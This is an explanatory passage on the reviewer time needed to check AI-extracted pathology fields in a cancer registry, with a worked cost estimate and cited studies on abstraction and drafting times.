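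Corrections are more useful when reviewers record why they rejected a value. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a lymphoma registry with 74 AI-extracted fields, in which reviewers assign a category to each rejected value. One category is configuration error, where the field's options or definition did not match clinical reality. If a reviewer rejects "grade 1" because the form has no option for "not stated", the hospital needs to change the form, because a stronger model would not fix the error.

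### How long a review takes

Here is the reviewer time for checking every high-consequence field, with invented but plausible assumptions:

- A cancer centre records 5,000 new patients a year, each with a one-page pathology report.
- A reviewer checks five values per patient: T, N, M, grade and side.
- Checking a value against its linked passage takes 30 seconds.
- Reading the rest of the report for omissions and additional tumours takes 2 minutes.

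The total is 5,000 × (5 × 0.5 + 2) = 22,500 minutes, or 375 hours, which is ten weeks of full-time work a year. The 30 seconds should be enough to check the heading and date as well. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Robotic Process Automation for Cancer Registry Data Abstraction*, manual extraction of 70 variables on stomach cancer averaged 19.5 minutes per patient, or about 17 seconds per variable.

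If the model gets 2% of the 25,000 values wrong, there are 500 errors to find. The benefit of the centre's 375 hours of review depends on how many the reviewer catches.

| Share of errors caught | Errors left | Reviewer time per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 350 | 2.5 hours |
| 50% | 250 | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | 100 | about 56 minutes |

The calculation does not hold for the M category, which usually depends on scans and clinic notes. In the study by Fuchs and colleagues, the median patient had 39 reports even after software had selected the most relevant ones. At one minute each, reading them would take 39 minutes per patient, or 3,250 hours a year for 5,000 patients.

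Reading all 39 reports would take longer than some registries need to abstract a whole case by hand. *Assessment of an EMR-integrated Onco-Insight hospital-based cancer registry system* reports that manual abstraction at Tata Memorial Centre in India took an average of 29 minutes per case. American registrars spend multiple hours on each case, according to Fuchs and colleagues, so they could read all 39 reports and still save time.

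AI drafts do not always save time, even when the reviewer checks less. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a pilot randomised trial, found no statistically significant difference in time between editing AI drafts and writing documents by hand in its main analysis, though the edited drafts generally scored higher for quality.

A centre could limit the full reading to patients whom a missed metastasis would harm most, such as those about to have major surgery that makes sense only if the cancer has not spread. If this group included 500 of the 5,000 patients, reading 39 reports for each would take 325 hours a year.
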